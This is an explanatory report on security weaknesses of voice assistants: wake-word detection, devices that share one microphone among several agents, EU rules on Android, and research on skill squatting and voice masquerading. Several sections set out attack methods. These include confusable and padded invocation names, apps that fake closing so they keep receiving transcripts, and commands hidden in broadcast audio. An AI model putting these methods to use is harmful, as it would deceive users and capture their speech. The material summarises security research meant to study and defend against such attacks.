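# Sound-based attacks on voice assistants when several AI agents share one microphone

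## How does a device decide that an agent has been called?

A voice agent is an AI assistant that a person can call and instruct by speaking, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini, Samsung's Bixby or Perplexity. A device usually starts an agent when it detects a set phrase, such as "Hey Siri" or "OK Google", called a wake word or hotword. Anyone who can make a sound near the device, or get its owner to play one, may therefore be able to start the agent and give it commands. Someone who publishes a service under an easily confused name may also receive requests meant for another service. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on commercial products. Newer devices run several agents behind one microphone, so they must decide which agent a sound was for, as well as whether it was for any of them.

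### From sound to action

*On the Security and Privacy Challenges of Virtual Assistants* (Bolton, Dargahi and colleagues, 2021) traces a request through Alexa. An Echo speaker monitors sound continuously but starts recording only when it detects the wake word. It then sends the recording to Amazon's servers, where a speech recogniser turns the speech into text and other software turns the text into instructions. Those instructions may open a voice app, a third-party service that the user reaches through the agent (Amazon calls it a skill). The app might play music or control a device in the house.

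The first step, listening for a wake phrase such as "Ok Google", has to happen on the device. Doing it on a server would mean streaming everyone's speech there all day, which *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) rules out for privacy and power reasons.

Apple's 2017 engineering article *Hey Siri* describes in unusual detail how such a detector works. Software divides the microphone's 16,000 samples per second into slices of about a hundredth of a second, computes the sound spectrum of each, and feeds about twenty slices at a time to a small neural network. The network outputs probabilities for about twenty classes of sound, which cover the pieces of "Hey Siri", silence, and other speech. A running score rises when the right pieces occur in the right order, and Siri starts if the score passes a threshold. Because the detector only measures how well a sound fits this pattern,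 without understanding language, any sound that fits well enough will start Siri.

A large network running all day would drain the battery, so Apple uses two-stage detection. In the first phones with this design, a small auxiliary processor ran a network with five layers of 32 units. When the network's score passed the threshold, the auxiliary processor woke the main processor, which analysed the signal again using five layers of 192 units. More checks followed, including one by the full recogniser on Apple's servers. If it transcribed the opening as, say, "Hey Seriously" instead of "Hey Siri", the server sent a cancellation and the phone went back to sleep.

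For iOS 17, Apple describes a longer sequence of stages, which runs entirely on the device where the hardware allows. The last stage examines the whole utterance to distinguish a request, such as "Siri, what time is it?", from other speech, such as "Let's go grab lunch". One of its three checks deliberately ignores the speech recogniser's output, because Apple's engineers found that recognisers tend to "hallucinate" the trigger phrase, which is very common in their training data. A check that relies on the transcript can repeat that mistake. Research on this last stage continues, and *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) proposes a self-correcting layer after the recogniser to suppress false wake-ups.

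Some newer systems replace the recogniser with an audio language model, which takes sound as input without a separate transcript. This probably removes some transcription errors, but it also means that text-based checks can't run unless the designers produce a transcript for them.

### How Android holds the audio back

Android separates these stages more explicitly than most published designs. The Android Open Source Project's *Sound Trigger* describes the lowest layer. Software loads a model of the wake word onto the audio hardware, typically a digital signal processor (DSP), a chip that handles sound on a fraction of the main processor's power. When the model finds a match, this layer sends an event to the layer above, in most cases without any audio, and stops detecting until software restarts it. The main processor then begins its own capture, and the project's *Concurrent capture* asks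 manufacturers to let this overlap with the DSP's capture.

Detecting a wake word on the main processor uses much more battery than detecting it on the DSP. *A big win for Android interoperability* (Nibeaudeau, 2026) reports that Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, had to use the main processor because Android reserved the DSP for Google and the phone's manufacturer. This raised battery use from roughly 1% to 15%.

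The device then runs a second check, which the comments in the Android Open Source Project's *HotwordDetectionService.java* (2020) describe as a "second stage validation before handing over the audio". The checking code belongs to the assistant's own software package but runs under a separate, isolated identity (Ugale, *Apply Assistant AudioPolicy to HotwordDetectionService*). It returns a yes or a no to the operating system. If the result is yes, the system notifies the main assistant, which then shows its interface. A code-change note in the e Foundation's copy of Android gives the same order of events. If the check exceeds its time limit, the system closes the microphone.

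The isolation works mostly by limiting what can leave the process. Under the Android 17 compatibility rules of the Android Open Source Project, a phone must not give the checker more than 30 seconds of microphone audio for a single hardware-triggered request, or buffered audio more than 8 seconds old. After a rejection, the checker may send out at most 5 bits, which can encode one of 32 values. That is enough for a reason code but far too little to carry a conversation. After a success, it may send up to 100 bytes, about one short sentence of text, in addition to the audio stream, which flows one way to the assistant while the phone shows its microphone indicator. The phone must also log the size of every transmission so that security researchers can inspect it.

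In Android's source code, the isolated process runs at the second stage, after the low-power chip has reported a match. Nibeaudeau places it at the first stage, on the chip itself, but the source code is the better authority on this.

These limits guard against an assistant whose maker might collect speech before anyone has called it. They do very little against an outsider. If a sound from a stranger's loudspeaker passes both checks, the system hands over the audio as its designers intended. The rules also bar apps that users install themselves from supplying the checker. According to Android Developers' *VoiceInteractionService*, Android keeps only the user's selected assistant running to detect wake words. But a July 2026 decision, summarised in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, obliges Google to let several services detect wake words at once by August 2028.

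### Two errors and one threshold

A detector can wake when nobody spoke the wake word, which is called a false acceptance, or fail to wake when somebody did, which is called a false rejection. Apple measures false acceptances per hour and false rejections as a share of attempts, and points out that because the units differ, it makes no sense to look for a setting at which the two are equal.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a household says the wake word 20 times in a day, and television and conversation produce another 200 sounds that slightly resemble it. The detector gives each sound a score from 0 to 100.

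| Threshold (invented) | Genuine calls missed, out of 20 | Other sounds accepted, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10 |
| 80 | 4 | 2 |
| 90 | 8 | 0 |

The trade-off arises because some real calls score lower than some other sounds. A mumbled call from across the room might score 70 and a line of television dialogue 75. A threshold of 60 accepts both, but raising it to 80 to reject the dialogue also rejects the call, and no threshold accepts only the call.

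The second stage is there because a better model can improve the trade-off between missed calls and false acceptances. With the first threshold still at 60, 19 of the 20 calls and 10 other sounds get through. If the stronger model then rejects one of those calls and nine of the other sounds, the household has two missed calls and one false acceptance, both fewer than with the single detector at 80. However, a genuine call has to pass every stage, so each further check against false acceptances tends to reject a few more real calls.

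Designers set the threshold according to which error they consider worse, a missed call or a false trigger. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) favours missed calls, because the user can repeat the phrase, whereas a false trigger wastes power and reduces trust. Apple makes a repeated phrase easier to detect by raising the sensitivity of the iPhone's detector for a few seconds after a near miss. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) chooses the threshold that misses the fewest calls while allowing no more than one false trigger every two hours on its validation recordings.

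Apple estimated false alarms on thousands of hours of podcasts and other recordings, aiming to measure rates as low as one a week. This is a fair estimate of how often everyday sounds will set off the detector, but it can't be used to predict how often an attacker could do so by searching for sounds that work, because those sounds need not resemble the recordings.

### Names that call an agent, names that open an app

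A wake word selects an agent. Once the agent is awake, an invocation name selects a voice app inside it. In "Alexa, open Spotify", "Alexa" is the wake word and "Spotify" is the invocation name. On a device with several agents, the wake word also distinguishes one agent from another. In its guidance for manufacturers, Amazon recommends an arbitrator, which is software that coordinates which agent activates.

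Wake words and invocation names go through different systems. The device compares sound with a handful of wake words that its makers chose and trained a detector for. An invocation name comes later, as part of open-ended speech, and the agent has to match the words it recognised against a catalogue that outside developers fill. A mistaken wake word can start an agent when nobody wanted one, while a mistaken invocation name gives a user who wanted one service a different developer's service instead.

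People who argue about voice security sometimes confuse wake words with invocation names. In a filing that opposed the European Commission's draft measures for Android, Apple (2026) cited research by Nan Zhang and colleagues as a demonstration that similar wake words can hijack commands. That research was about confusable invocation names for third-party skills on Alexa and Google Home. Apple may still be right about wake words, but it would need separate evidence to show that.

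### What an attacker needs

The attacks sort fairly well by the kind of access they require.

One kind of attacker needs only a published voice app. Amazon and Google run stores that accept voice apps from outside developers, and Bolton and colleagues consider malicious uploads a serious concern because users cannot assume that an app from the store is safe. *Hands-Free Authentication for Virtual Assistants with Trusted IoT Device and Machine Learning* also lists incomplete certification of voice apps among the weaknesses of these systems. The user wakes the agent in the normal way, so the attacker does not have to interfere with the wake word detector. In invocation-name squatting, an app with a similar name opens instead of the one the user requested. In voice masquerading, an app that is already running poses as another app or as the agent. The attacker can be any distance from the device,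 but has to get the app past the store's review and then wait for someone to speak.

A second attacker needs a sound source near the device. This attacker targets the earliest stages: the microphone, which can turn some frequencies beyond human hearing into speech-like signals, then the wake word detector and the recogniser. Bolton and colleagues thought ultrasonic injection, which people can't hear, was a limited threat in practice because it takes planning, sophisticated equipment and physical proximity. However, the same review describes a case where the attacker could be anywhere, because the sound source was a compromised gadget already in the victim's home. That case also used a malicious skill, so a single attack can combine more than one kind of access.

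The remaining route is audio that the victim plays, such as an advertisement, a video or a song. The best-known example involved no technical trickery. In 2017 Burger King broadcast a television commercial containing the words "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and Apple recounts that it set off viewers' Google Home speakers. *Health and Fitness Apps for Hands-Free Voice-Activated Assistants* describes the episode as exposing a vulnerability. This route also exploits the wake word detector and the recogniser, but one broadcast reaches many living rooms at once, and the attacker cannot control the volume, room or timing. A subtler variant hides the command in an adversarial perturbation, a small change to audio that alters what a machine recognises without alerting a human listener.

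### Why a voice proves so little

Speech has no equivalent of the cryptographic signature that a network message can carry, which the receiver checks against a key. A microphone records all the sound that reaches it, from people and loudspeakers alike, as a single waveform, and nothing in that waveform reliably identifies the source. The wake word doesn't identify the speaker either, because it is public and usually the same for every customer. Bolton and colleagues found little voice authentication in the assistants they reviewed, which would respond to any voice that spoke the wake word.

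Some devices also use speaker recognition to check who said the wake phrase. An iPhone's owner records five sample phrases, and the phone compares each later "Hey Siri" with them, accepting the call if the voices are similar enough. Apple introduced this to reduce the annoyance of false triggers, a more modest aim than proving identity. The comparison depends on another threshold, so it can accept someone else's voice or reject the owner's. A recording of the owner can also pass the check, and *Hands-Free Authentication for Virtual Assistants with Trusted IoT Device and Machine Learning* gives replay as an example of an attack that is simple to execute.

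Even a weaker guarantee, that the same person spoke the wake word and the command, takes special effort. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) found that a strong general-purpose recogniser could transcribe commands well but could not determine whether they came from the wake word's speaker. Software that labels speakers also did poorly, assigning the wake word and the command to different people in 24.2% of the cases where one person had spoken both. A purpose-built system that combines an acoustic encoder with a language model did much better. It rejected about 92% of the commands it should have refused, but also about 9% of genuine ones.

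A device that could reliably verify who is speaking would block most commands from stray loudspeakers and televisions, but it would not stop a malicious voice app, because in that case the voice really is the owner's.

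## Where do several agents already listen through one microphone?

Some smart speakers already run two agents at once, each with its own wake word, and Samsung sells a phone that offers three. In the European Union, an order requires Google to make this possible on Android phones too, unless a court annuls it.

Many more devices hold several agents but listen for only one. A phone may have four AI apps, for example, but let its owner call only one of them by voice. A device can also have two wake words for a single agent. Schenck (2026), in *Google is officially entering its 'Hey Gemini' era*, reports that the smart glasses from Google, Samsung and two eyewear brands, on pre-order since 12 November 2026, accept both "Hey Gemini" and "Hey Google". The second phrase adds another way to wake the glasses by mistake, but it can't send a request to the wrong agent because both phrases call Gemini.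 That error is possible only when two or more agents have active wake words.

### Amazon's push for simultaneous wake words

Amazon and more than 30 other companies announced the Voice Interoperability Initiative in autumn 2019. They wanted people to choose an agent for each request by saying its name, instead of choosing one agent for the whole device. Google, Apple and Samsung, whose own agents come with most phones, did not join at launch.

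A year later the initiative had 77 members, according to *Voice Interoperability Initiative Welcomes Facebook, Garmin and Xiaomi* (Rubenson, 2020). Dolby had also joined, and the members included electronics brands, carmakers, telecoms operators and hardware suppliers. Growth then slowed sharply. Amazon's undated web page *Voice Interoperability Initiative*, published some years later, gives the membership as "more than 80".

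Amazon's design guide for the members recommends that a device with several registered agents listen for all their wake words at once. It also covers two situations that arise only on shared devices. When a user asks one agent for something that only another can do, the guide suggests that the first agent summon the second without passing on any data or context, so the user presumably has to repeat the request. The guide also recommends that basic controls, such as stopping a timer or changing the volume, work through any agent, even if another one started the task. Amazon also published a software toolkit for building such devices, with a library and a sample application.

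These were recommendations, and few products with simultaneous wake words are easy to document. Facebook's Portal, a video-calling screen, had Alexa built in, and a Facebook manager quoted by Rubenson spoke of letting "multiple voice services" coexist on it. The clearest case is a range of JBL speakers, released by Harman in 2023, that runs Alexa and Google Assistant at the same time. Amazon calls this an industry first. The speakers came out four years after the initiative began, and Google had stayed out of its launch, so the membership list is a poor guide to which agents share a device. The pairing may not last in its original form, because Google has been replacing Google Assistant with Gemini.

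The evidence for cars is weaker. Carmakers and Garmin, which makes navigation equipment, joined the initiative, but joining committed them to a goal rather than a product. A car could offer both its maker's own agent and Alexa but let the driver call only one by voice.

### Three agents on the Galaxy S26

Samsung announced the Galaxy S26 phones in February 2026 with three agents: its own Bixby, Google's Gemini, and the assistant from the AI search company Perplexity. Android Authority reported that Samsung justified the choice with research in which nearly eight in ten users relied on more than two AI agents. Perplexity's assistant was to have its own wake word, "Hey Plex".

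That wake word soon disappeared when the phone's first software update removed the "Hey Plex detection" switch from the Perplexity app (SamMobile, 2026). Android Authority's *'Hey Plex' mysteriously disappears from Galaxy S26 series* (2026) reports that some owners had never had it, because their phones did not list Perplexity as a voice option. On 10 March Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, wrote on X that the wake word was changing to "Hey Perplexity". 9to5Google's *Galaxy S26 switching to 'Hey Perplexity' wake word* took this as confirmation that the removal was temporary. Srinivas soon deleted the post, and Samsung took its original announcement off its website. A week later Samsung attributed the change to an "ongoing product refinement process".

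Samsung's statement gave no specific reason for the new name. Android Authority noted that another Plex already exists, and SamMobile called the motive unclear. If Samsung changed the name because of the other Plex, the conflict was between brands and does not necessarily mean that any detector had confused two sounds.

For some weeks, the S26 therefore had only two agents that owners could start by voice. They could still open Perplexity with the side button or from its icon, but Android Central's *Samsung already nuked the only cool thing about the Galaxy S26's AI* counted only "two hands-free assistants", Bixby and Gemini. In April, SamMobile reported that version 2.81.2 of the Perplexity app contained unused screens for "Hey Perplexity". Samsung's instructions for using Perplexity on the S26 give the wake phrase as "Hey Plex" in the version dated 27 February (Samsung, 2026) and as "Hey,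 Perplexity" in the version dated 16 June (Samsung, 2026).

Perplexity can apparently listen for its wake word without replacing Gemini as the phone's default digital assistant, because the setup steps treat the two settings separately. The default assistant is the one that opens when the owner holds down the side button. The wake word has its own menu, called Voice wake-up, where the owner selects Perplexity, turns on detection and records a voice sample. Both versions of the instructions open by telling the owner to make Perplexity the default, which reads like a requirement for listening, but the wake-word steps do not mention the default role.

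The three wake words probably work at the same time. SamMobile described the update as cutting the number of agents that owners could call by voice from three to two, which fits separate detectors running side by side. But Samsung does not state in its instructions that all three can be on together, and the menus could look the same if turning on one detector turned off another. Settling this would take a test with all three switched on.

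If they do run together, Samsung must have a way around Android's usual limit of one listening assistant, and it seems to have built its own. In January, Android Authority found code in Perplexity's app for hotword services specific to Samsung. Samsung also tells owners who can't find Perplexity in the list to update a separate Voice wake-up app from its Galaxy Store. As the phone's manufacturer, Samsung has access to the low-power audio chip and can share that access with a partner. A rival of Perplexity's without such a deal would have no equivalent way around the limit.

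Samsung's support pages conflict on which agents owners can wake by voice. An undated American page, *Perplexity app functionality issues on Galaxy phone*, says voice wake-up is "currently available for Bixby and Gemini" and advises owners to open Perplexity from its icon for now. That page may be older than the June instructions. The feature may also differ between countries, as Samsung warns in those instructions. The June page is the better guide to what Samsung intends, but it doesn't show that every S26 owner can now call three agents.

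Perplexity remains part of Samsung's plans. *Samsung quietly expands Modes and Routines with AI and 7 presets* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a November test version of Samsung's software in which an automated routine can send a written prompt to Gemini or Perplexity. Perplexity answers aloud without anyone touching the phone. Gemini fills in the prompt but waits for a tap, because Google's app blocks Samsung's request to send it. Such a routine starts an agent without a wake word, so the test provides no evidence about wake-word detection, but it does mean that the microphone is only one way to start an agent on a shared phone.

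### What the European Union requires

Perplexity needed a manufacturer's help to get a wake word on the S26. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision meant to remove that need on Android phones in the EU. The decision is based on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give competitors free access to the hardware and software features that their own services use. It specifies how this requirement applies to 11 Android features that matter to AI services, including wake-word detection.

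Under the decision, users must be able to call a rival agent by voice much as they now call Gemini with "Hey Google", including when the screen is off or the phone is saving battery. Google may not limit this to agents that hold a default role, or add unnecessary settings or extra steps. The duty also covers Android phones from other manufacturers. According to the European Commission, around 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device.

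The dates for wake words come in two stages, and the preparations for a certification scheme come before both.

| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for five sensitive features |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open wake-word detection to other companies' agents, in Android 18 |
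| 1 August 2028 | Let several agents detect their wake words at the same time, in Android 19 |

Accounts of the decision sometimes confuse the last two dates. The European Commission applies the August 2028 date only to concurrent detection, but *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), a legal analysis of the final measures, gives it for wake-word detection as a whole. In the year between the two dates, it seems a phone could comply while listening for one agent at a time, as long as the user can choose which.

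The five sensitive features are the ones for which Google may demand proof that an agent meets privacy, security and integrity standards:

- screen automation, in which an agent operates other apps as a person would
- structured on-device integration, in which an agent carries out set tasks inside other apps, such as sending a message
- system integration, which includes changing the phone's settings
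- centralised access to the data that apps store on the phone
- context-aware intelligence, in which an agent uses the screen and sensors to make suggestions nobody asked for

Google and independent certifiers will assess the applicants, with four weeks for each decision. The final measures, as quoted in a Wolters Kluwer analysis, require among other conditions that an agent be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also suspend a certified agent if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm. The analysis objects that such conditions give regulators nothing definite to test and let Google screen its own competitors on the features that matter most to them.

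The five do not include wake-word detection or access to ambient data, which covers continuous streams from the microphone and other sensors. An agent could therefore gain the right to listen without being certified, although it would still need the user's consent. If Google sets up the scheme, the agent would have to be certified to send a message through another app or change a setting using these features. Certification may limit what an agent can do after waking by mistake, but it does not test how often that happens.

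For all 11 features, the Digital Markets Act allows Google to take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of the system. Google could therefore in principle set technical conditions for wake words too, if it could justify them. Google and Apple have both objected to the decision on security grounds, and how much risk it creates is disputed.

### How many wake words fit on the chip

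An agent with a legal right to listen may still not fit on the device's low-power audio chip, or DSP. The chip has a fixed amount of memory and can run only a limited number of tasks at once, because its designers keep it small to save power.

Each extra wake word takes more computation and memory. A detector like Apple's scores the sound about a hundred times a second, all day, so three separate detectors would do three times the work and need memory for three models. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip has 900 kilobytes free and each model takes 250, so only three fit. The phone then has to refuse a fourth agent or run its detector on the main processor, which drains the battery much faster, as Home Assistant found.

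The Commission acknowledged this limit in the draft measures it published in April. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, an analysis of that draft, quotes a clause under which concurrent detection "may be limited by the capabilities of the DSP". The draft set no minimum number of wake words a phone had to support. The analysis warns that Google could therefore cite hardware limits as a reason to load fewer of its rivals' models.

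In its summary of the final decision, the European Commission does not repeat that clause, though the legal text may still contain it. The Commission does state that the measures demand nothing "beyond what the devices can already technically sustain", and that the rules on voice activation apply only to devices that already contain the necessary chip, so manufacturers don't have to add hardware. Either way, the practical effect may be much the same, because a phone whose chip has room for two models can't be made to run five.

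The draft required Google to create or open a programming interface through which developers could load their own first-stage wake-word models. The final measures, as Wolters Kluwer points out, require only "the ability to enrol a sound model" and to store and retrieve it. Google is therefore free to choose the method, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether rivals get the same treatment as Gemini than if they could test a published interface directly.

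Equal treatment is hard to verify even when every model fits. When several AI models compete for the same processor, the lower-priority ones slow down more, according to research that Wolters Kluwer cites in the analysis of the draft. An agent could have the same formal rights as Gemini and still respond more slowly, and nobody outside Google could easily tell whether the cause was the chip or the way Google's software schedules work on it.

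### The court challenge

The decision leaves the design of all this to Google. Nibeaudeau, whose open-source project stands to gain from the decision, worries about "malicious compliance", a solution that is technically sound but unusable in practice. Outsiders may have trouble spotting such a solution early. Google must regularly report its progress to the Commission, but the final measures require it to routinely supply a publishable version of only the final report on each feature. The draft measures had also required public versions of the monthly and other interim reports.

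On 28 September 2026, Google Ireland and Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part, in a case that Digital Policy Alert lists as T-639/26. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google says the Commission's orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also argues Android is already open to other services. The Galaxy S26 gives that argument some support, because a rival agent, Perplexity, has a wake word on that Android phone. But Perplexity got it through Samsung, and the decision is about agents that have no such partner.

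The measures are binding in the meantime, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). An action for annulment does not by itself suspend an EU decision, so Google must keep working towards the 2027 and 2028 deadlines unless the court orders otherwise.

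## Can a service with a similar name be opened in place of the one requested?

Researchers have got both Alexa and Google Assistant to open a similarly named service instead of the one requested, using voice apps they built for the purpose. They have found much less evidence of anyone doing this maliciously. Searches of the Alexa store found many confusable names but no clear case of a developer copying a name to cheat users. Both platforms have changed since most of the tests. Google shut down its third-party voice apps in 2023, and Amazon is replacing the original Alexa with Alexa+, which is built on language models and connects to outside services in new ways.

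### Two routes to the wrong app

Capital One, an American bank, had an Alexa app that customers opened by saying "Alexa, open Capital One". In *Dangerous Skills*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues use it to illustrate two forms of invocation-name squatting. In the first, an attacker publishes an app called "Capital Won". The two names sound the same, so the speech recogniser may choose the wrong spelling, which opens the attacker's app. In the second, the attacker publishes "Capital One Please". A customer who says "Alexa, open Capital One please" has spoken the full name of the attacker's app. At the time, Alexa and Google Assistant both opened the app whose name matched the longest stretch of the request, so this customer would get the attacker's app.

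Better speech recognition would help against the first route but not the second, in which the agent transcribes every word correctly.

On a phone, people normally install an app before they use it, which gives them a chance to notice a wrong name or developer. Voice apps needed no installation, and Alexa would open a matching one as soon as somebody asked. The attacker's app could then request whatever the customer would have told the real one, such as a home address, or give out a false customer service number.

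### Names that sound alike

An attacker who relies on sound has to choose a name in advance, so only predictable errors are useful. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) tested how predictable Alexa's errors were by sending it 11,460 recordings of single words. The recordings covered 188 words, read by 60 speakers from six US dialect regions. Alexa sometimes transcribed the same recording differently, so the researchers submitted each one 50 times. It returned the right word in 68.9% of these attempts. Accuracy is probably higher for everyday requests, since a single word gives a recogniser no context.

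The researchers counted a word as having a systematic error if Alexa got it wrong more than half the time and a single wrong answer made up more than half of those errors. Of the 188 words, 24 (about 13%) had a systematic error. In eight cases, the right and wrong words were spelled differently but sounded identical. In ten others, the two words differed by one phoneme, a unit of sound such as the vowel that separates "bit" from "bat".

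Kumar and colleagues then tested whether such errors could send a request to the wrong app. Using half of the speakers, they identified 27 words with a predictable error. For each word they created two apps, one named after the word and the other after the likely mistake, and used recordings of the other 30 speakers to ask for the first. The second app opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs. For 18 of these pairs it opened in more than half of the attempts, including three pairs where it opened every time. For the other seven it opened in 3% to 27% of attempts. The tests ran in Amazon's developer environment, and the researchers had to assume that the public store would behave the same way.

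The researchers chose these words because Alexa got them wrong, so the result of 25 out of 27 can't be generalized to all app names. To estimate the wider risk, they broke words into phonemes and predicted which ones Alexa would confuse, and found that an attacker could in theory squat about 72% of the names in the Alexa store. But when they tested the method on recordings of 12,869 new words, Alexa made a predicted error on only 3,606, so the true share is probably much lower.

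Alexa also made different errors with different speakers, which could let an attacker target a particular group. Kumar and colleagues called this variant spear skill squatting, after spear phishing, in which fraudsters tailor messages to their recipients. They built 11 pairs of apps around errors that Alexa made systematically in only one region, and 12 pairs around errors it made systematically only for men or only for women. Eight of the regional pairs and ten of the gender pairs worked significantly better on the intended group than on speakers overall. In the most uneven regional case, the wrong app opened for 59% of requests from the target region and 15% overall. But each region had only ten speakers, so a few distinctive voices may explain part of the difference.

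Zhang and colleagues tested real app names, which are often longer than one word. They sampled 100 from each platform's store and had synthetic voices and 20 people speak them to an Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini. Both agents got some names wrong, but this usually did no harm, because an agent would still open the right app if its transcription was close enough and no other app had that name. For names that the agents got wrong every time, the researchers then registered apps under the wrong transcriptions in the platforms' test modes. Requests in synthetic voices opened the wrong app in 108 of 170 attempts on Alexa and 30 of 55 on Google Assistant.

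In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, a 2021 study, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues tested 36 pairs of existing Alexa apps with nearly identical-sounding names. For 28 pairs, Alexa opened the same app whichever name the synthetic voice read, and it generally opened the app with the standard spelling rather than the misspelt one. This would usually have kept a squatter with a misspelt name from intercepting requests, but it would also have diverted requests from an honest business with an unconventional spelling if another developer held the conventional one.

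### Added words, and why Google did better

The second route depends on how people phrase their requests. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 105 Amazon Echo owners and 51 Google Home owners who had used voice apps. More than 85% said they had put extra words such as "please" or "my" around an app's name. The researchers suspected that the multiple-choice format had inflated this figure, so they also asked users to write their own examples. Half of the Echo owners and 41% of the Google Home owners included "please" in at least one example. About 28% of all respondents recalled opening an app they had not intended to, although ordinary recognition errors could explain many of those cases.

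To test this route, the researchers picked ten apps on each platform and made four imitations of each app, adding a different common word to its name each time. The table shows the results alongside the per-speaker averages for human speakers in the earlier trial of 100 names.

| Test by Zhang and colleagues | Alexa | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requests transcribed wrongly | 115 of 200 | 21 of 200 |
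| Names transcribed wrongly every time | 45 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Imitations with an added word that opened | 37 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

Google's recogniser made far fewer mistakes with these names, so sound-alikes had fewer chances to be opened by mistake. Google also had stricter rules. It did not allow two apps to share an invocation name, whereas Amazon did, and it appears to have filtered out names containing certain added words. The ten imitations that opened on Google Assistant all used the same added word, which the filter evidently did not cover. The filter was also easy to get past with slightly altered spellings.

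Google's store was also much smaller, so it had fewer names that could be confused with one another. In November 2017 it held 1,001 voice apps, while Alexa had 19,670 from third parties.

### Test apps that real customers opened

Zhang and colleagues also put harmless test apps in the public Alexa store. Four imitated a popular app for playing soothing sounds and used the same name or a similar one. A fifth, the control, offered a similar service under a name that users were unlikely to confuse with any other.

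Over three weeks, users of the imitations opened the app and left at once an average of 0.33 to 0.73 times each, depending on the app, compared with 0.06 times for the control. They also made about twice as many requests that the app could not handle, and more than a fifth of those were for sounds that only the popular app offered. Both patterns suggest that many people noticed they had reached the wrong app. The paper gives inconsistent totals for the number of users, but the comparison with the control comes from a single set of figures.

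The popular app's name was an ordinary description of what it played, so some of these customers may have wanted any app of that kind, whereas someone who asks for a bank by name wants that bank. The experiment is good evidence that an app with a similar name will receive real requests, but it can't be used to predict how many requests a squatter would divert from a distinctive brand.

### Apps that pretend to close

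Voice masquerading was possible because Alexa and Google Assistant ran one voice app at a time and passed it most of what the user said, including some requests meant for the assistant itself. If the user asked for a different app, the running app could fake the handover and answer as that app. If the user told it to stop, it could say goodbye but silently keep the session open and continue receiving transcripts of speech in the room. Zhang and colleagues built a prototype that could stay open for minutes after seeming to close, and longer if people kept talking.

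Their survey suggests that users would give such an app many opportunities. While using one voice app, about a quarter of respondents had tried to open another, and roughly half had tried to change the volume. To close an app, 91% of the Alexa users said "stop", which Alexa left to the app to carry out. Only 14% said "exit", which Alexa carried out itself. Most respondents took a spoken farewell or silence as a sign that the conversation had ended, and an app can fake either.

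Google Assistant marked each change of app with a spoken announcement and a short sound. But the researchers could play a recording of both from within an app, and participants did not notice the difference.

The public test apps also received commands that a dishonest developer could have exploited. Users tried to switch to another app in 52 of the 9,582 requests and tried to stop in 485. The researchers did not exploit any of these requests, so the figures show how many opportunities for deception arose, not how many deceptions would have succeeded.

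### What the stores let through

Amazon's reviewers approved all five of the apps that Zhang and colleagues submitted, and Google's approved the one they submitted there.

Lentzsch and colleagues later found that the developer's name also offered little protection. They opened developer accounts and published apps under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings, so a customer who looked up the developer would have found a trusted brand. Amazon flagged their attempt to use Philips, which suggests that the result depended on which employee did the check.

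According to Amazon's *Choose the Invocation Name for a Custom Skill*, a developer cannot change an app's invocation name once Amazon has certified the app. But the app's code may run on a server that the developer controls, and Amazon did not review the app again when that code changed. To test this, Lentzsch and colleagues published a trip planner and then changed it to ask users for their phone numbers.

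Amazon let several Alexa apps use the same invocation name, so a squatter did not need a similar one. Lentzsch and colleagues collected 90,194 different apps from the Alexa stores of seven countries in January 2020. In the American store, 9,948 apps shared an invocation name with at least one other. When a user asked for an app by a shared name, Alexa picked one by rules that Amazon had not published.

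The researchers tried to work out those rules by testing pairs of apps with the same name. Alexa usually opened the app with more customer ratings, with an odds ratio of 16, which corresponds to 40 of 50 pairs. However, the ratings may be a result of Alexa's choice rather than its cause, because an app that Alexa has opened appears in the user's Alexa phone app, where it is easy to rate.

In a small experiment, researchers published two Alexa apps under the same name, about ten days apart. Alexa chose the newer one for three new accounts, even though that app asked for more personal information, and still chose it after 12 volunteers had rated the older one. An attacker therefore could not rely on ratings to get an app chosen over another with the same name, but customers could not know which app would open.

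### When an app outranks a built-in command

People often give Alexa a command without naming an app, for example to switch off a light. Alexa then ranks the functions and apps that could carry it out. In 2024, Ding, Liao and colleagues reported in *Command Hijacking on Voice-Controlled IoT in Amazon Alexa Platform* that a third-party app could sometimes outrank Alexa's own smart-home function for the same words. The wrong software could therefore receive a request even when Alexa had transcribed it perfectly.

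Unlike squatting, this attack requires the user to have already enabled the malicious app, and even then it did not always work. Amazon keeps the ranking process hidden, so the researchers could only infer its rules from repeated trials. They had more trouble diverting commands that named an app. In tests with an app for controlling a car, they diverted all six general commands they tried but neither of the two that named the app.

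In one of the two pairs that failed in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the word Alexa was likely to hear by mistake was also a built-in command, and Alexa carried out that command instead of opening the third-party app. Together, the two studies suggest that neither built-in functions nor third-party apps reliably take priority.

Ding and colleagues also ran an automated test on 488 third-party smart-home apps from the store. They found 52 that could take over a built-in command and 26 that did something other than what the command implied. Many of these problems probably came from careless design: 17 of the 52 apps had defined their own version of a household setting such as "away mode", and some of the 26 had no working code for the action. Two apps were more worrying because they took extra actions with locks or garage doors, but even in these cases it isn't possible to tell from the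 logs whether the developer meant harm.

### Little sign of deliberate squatting

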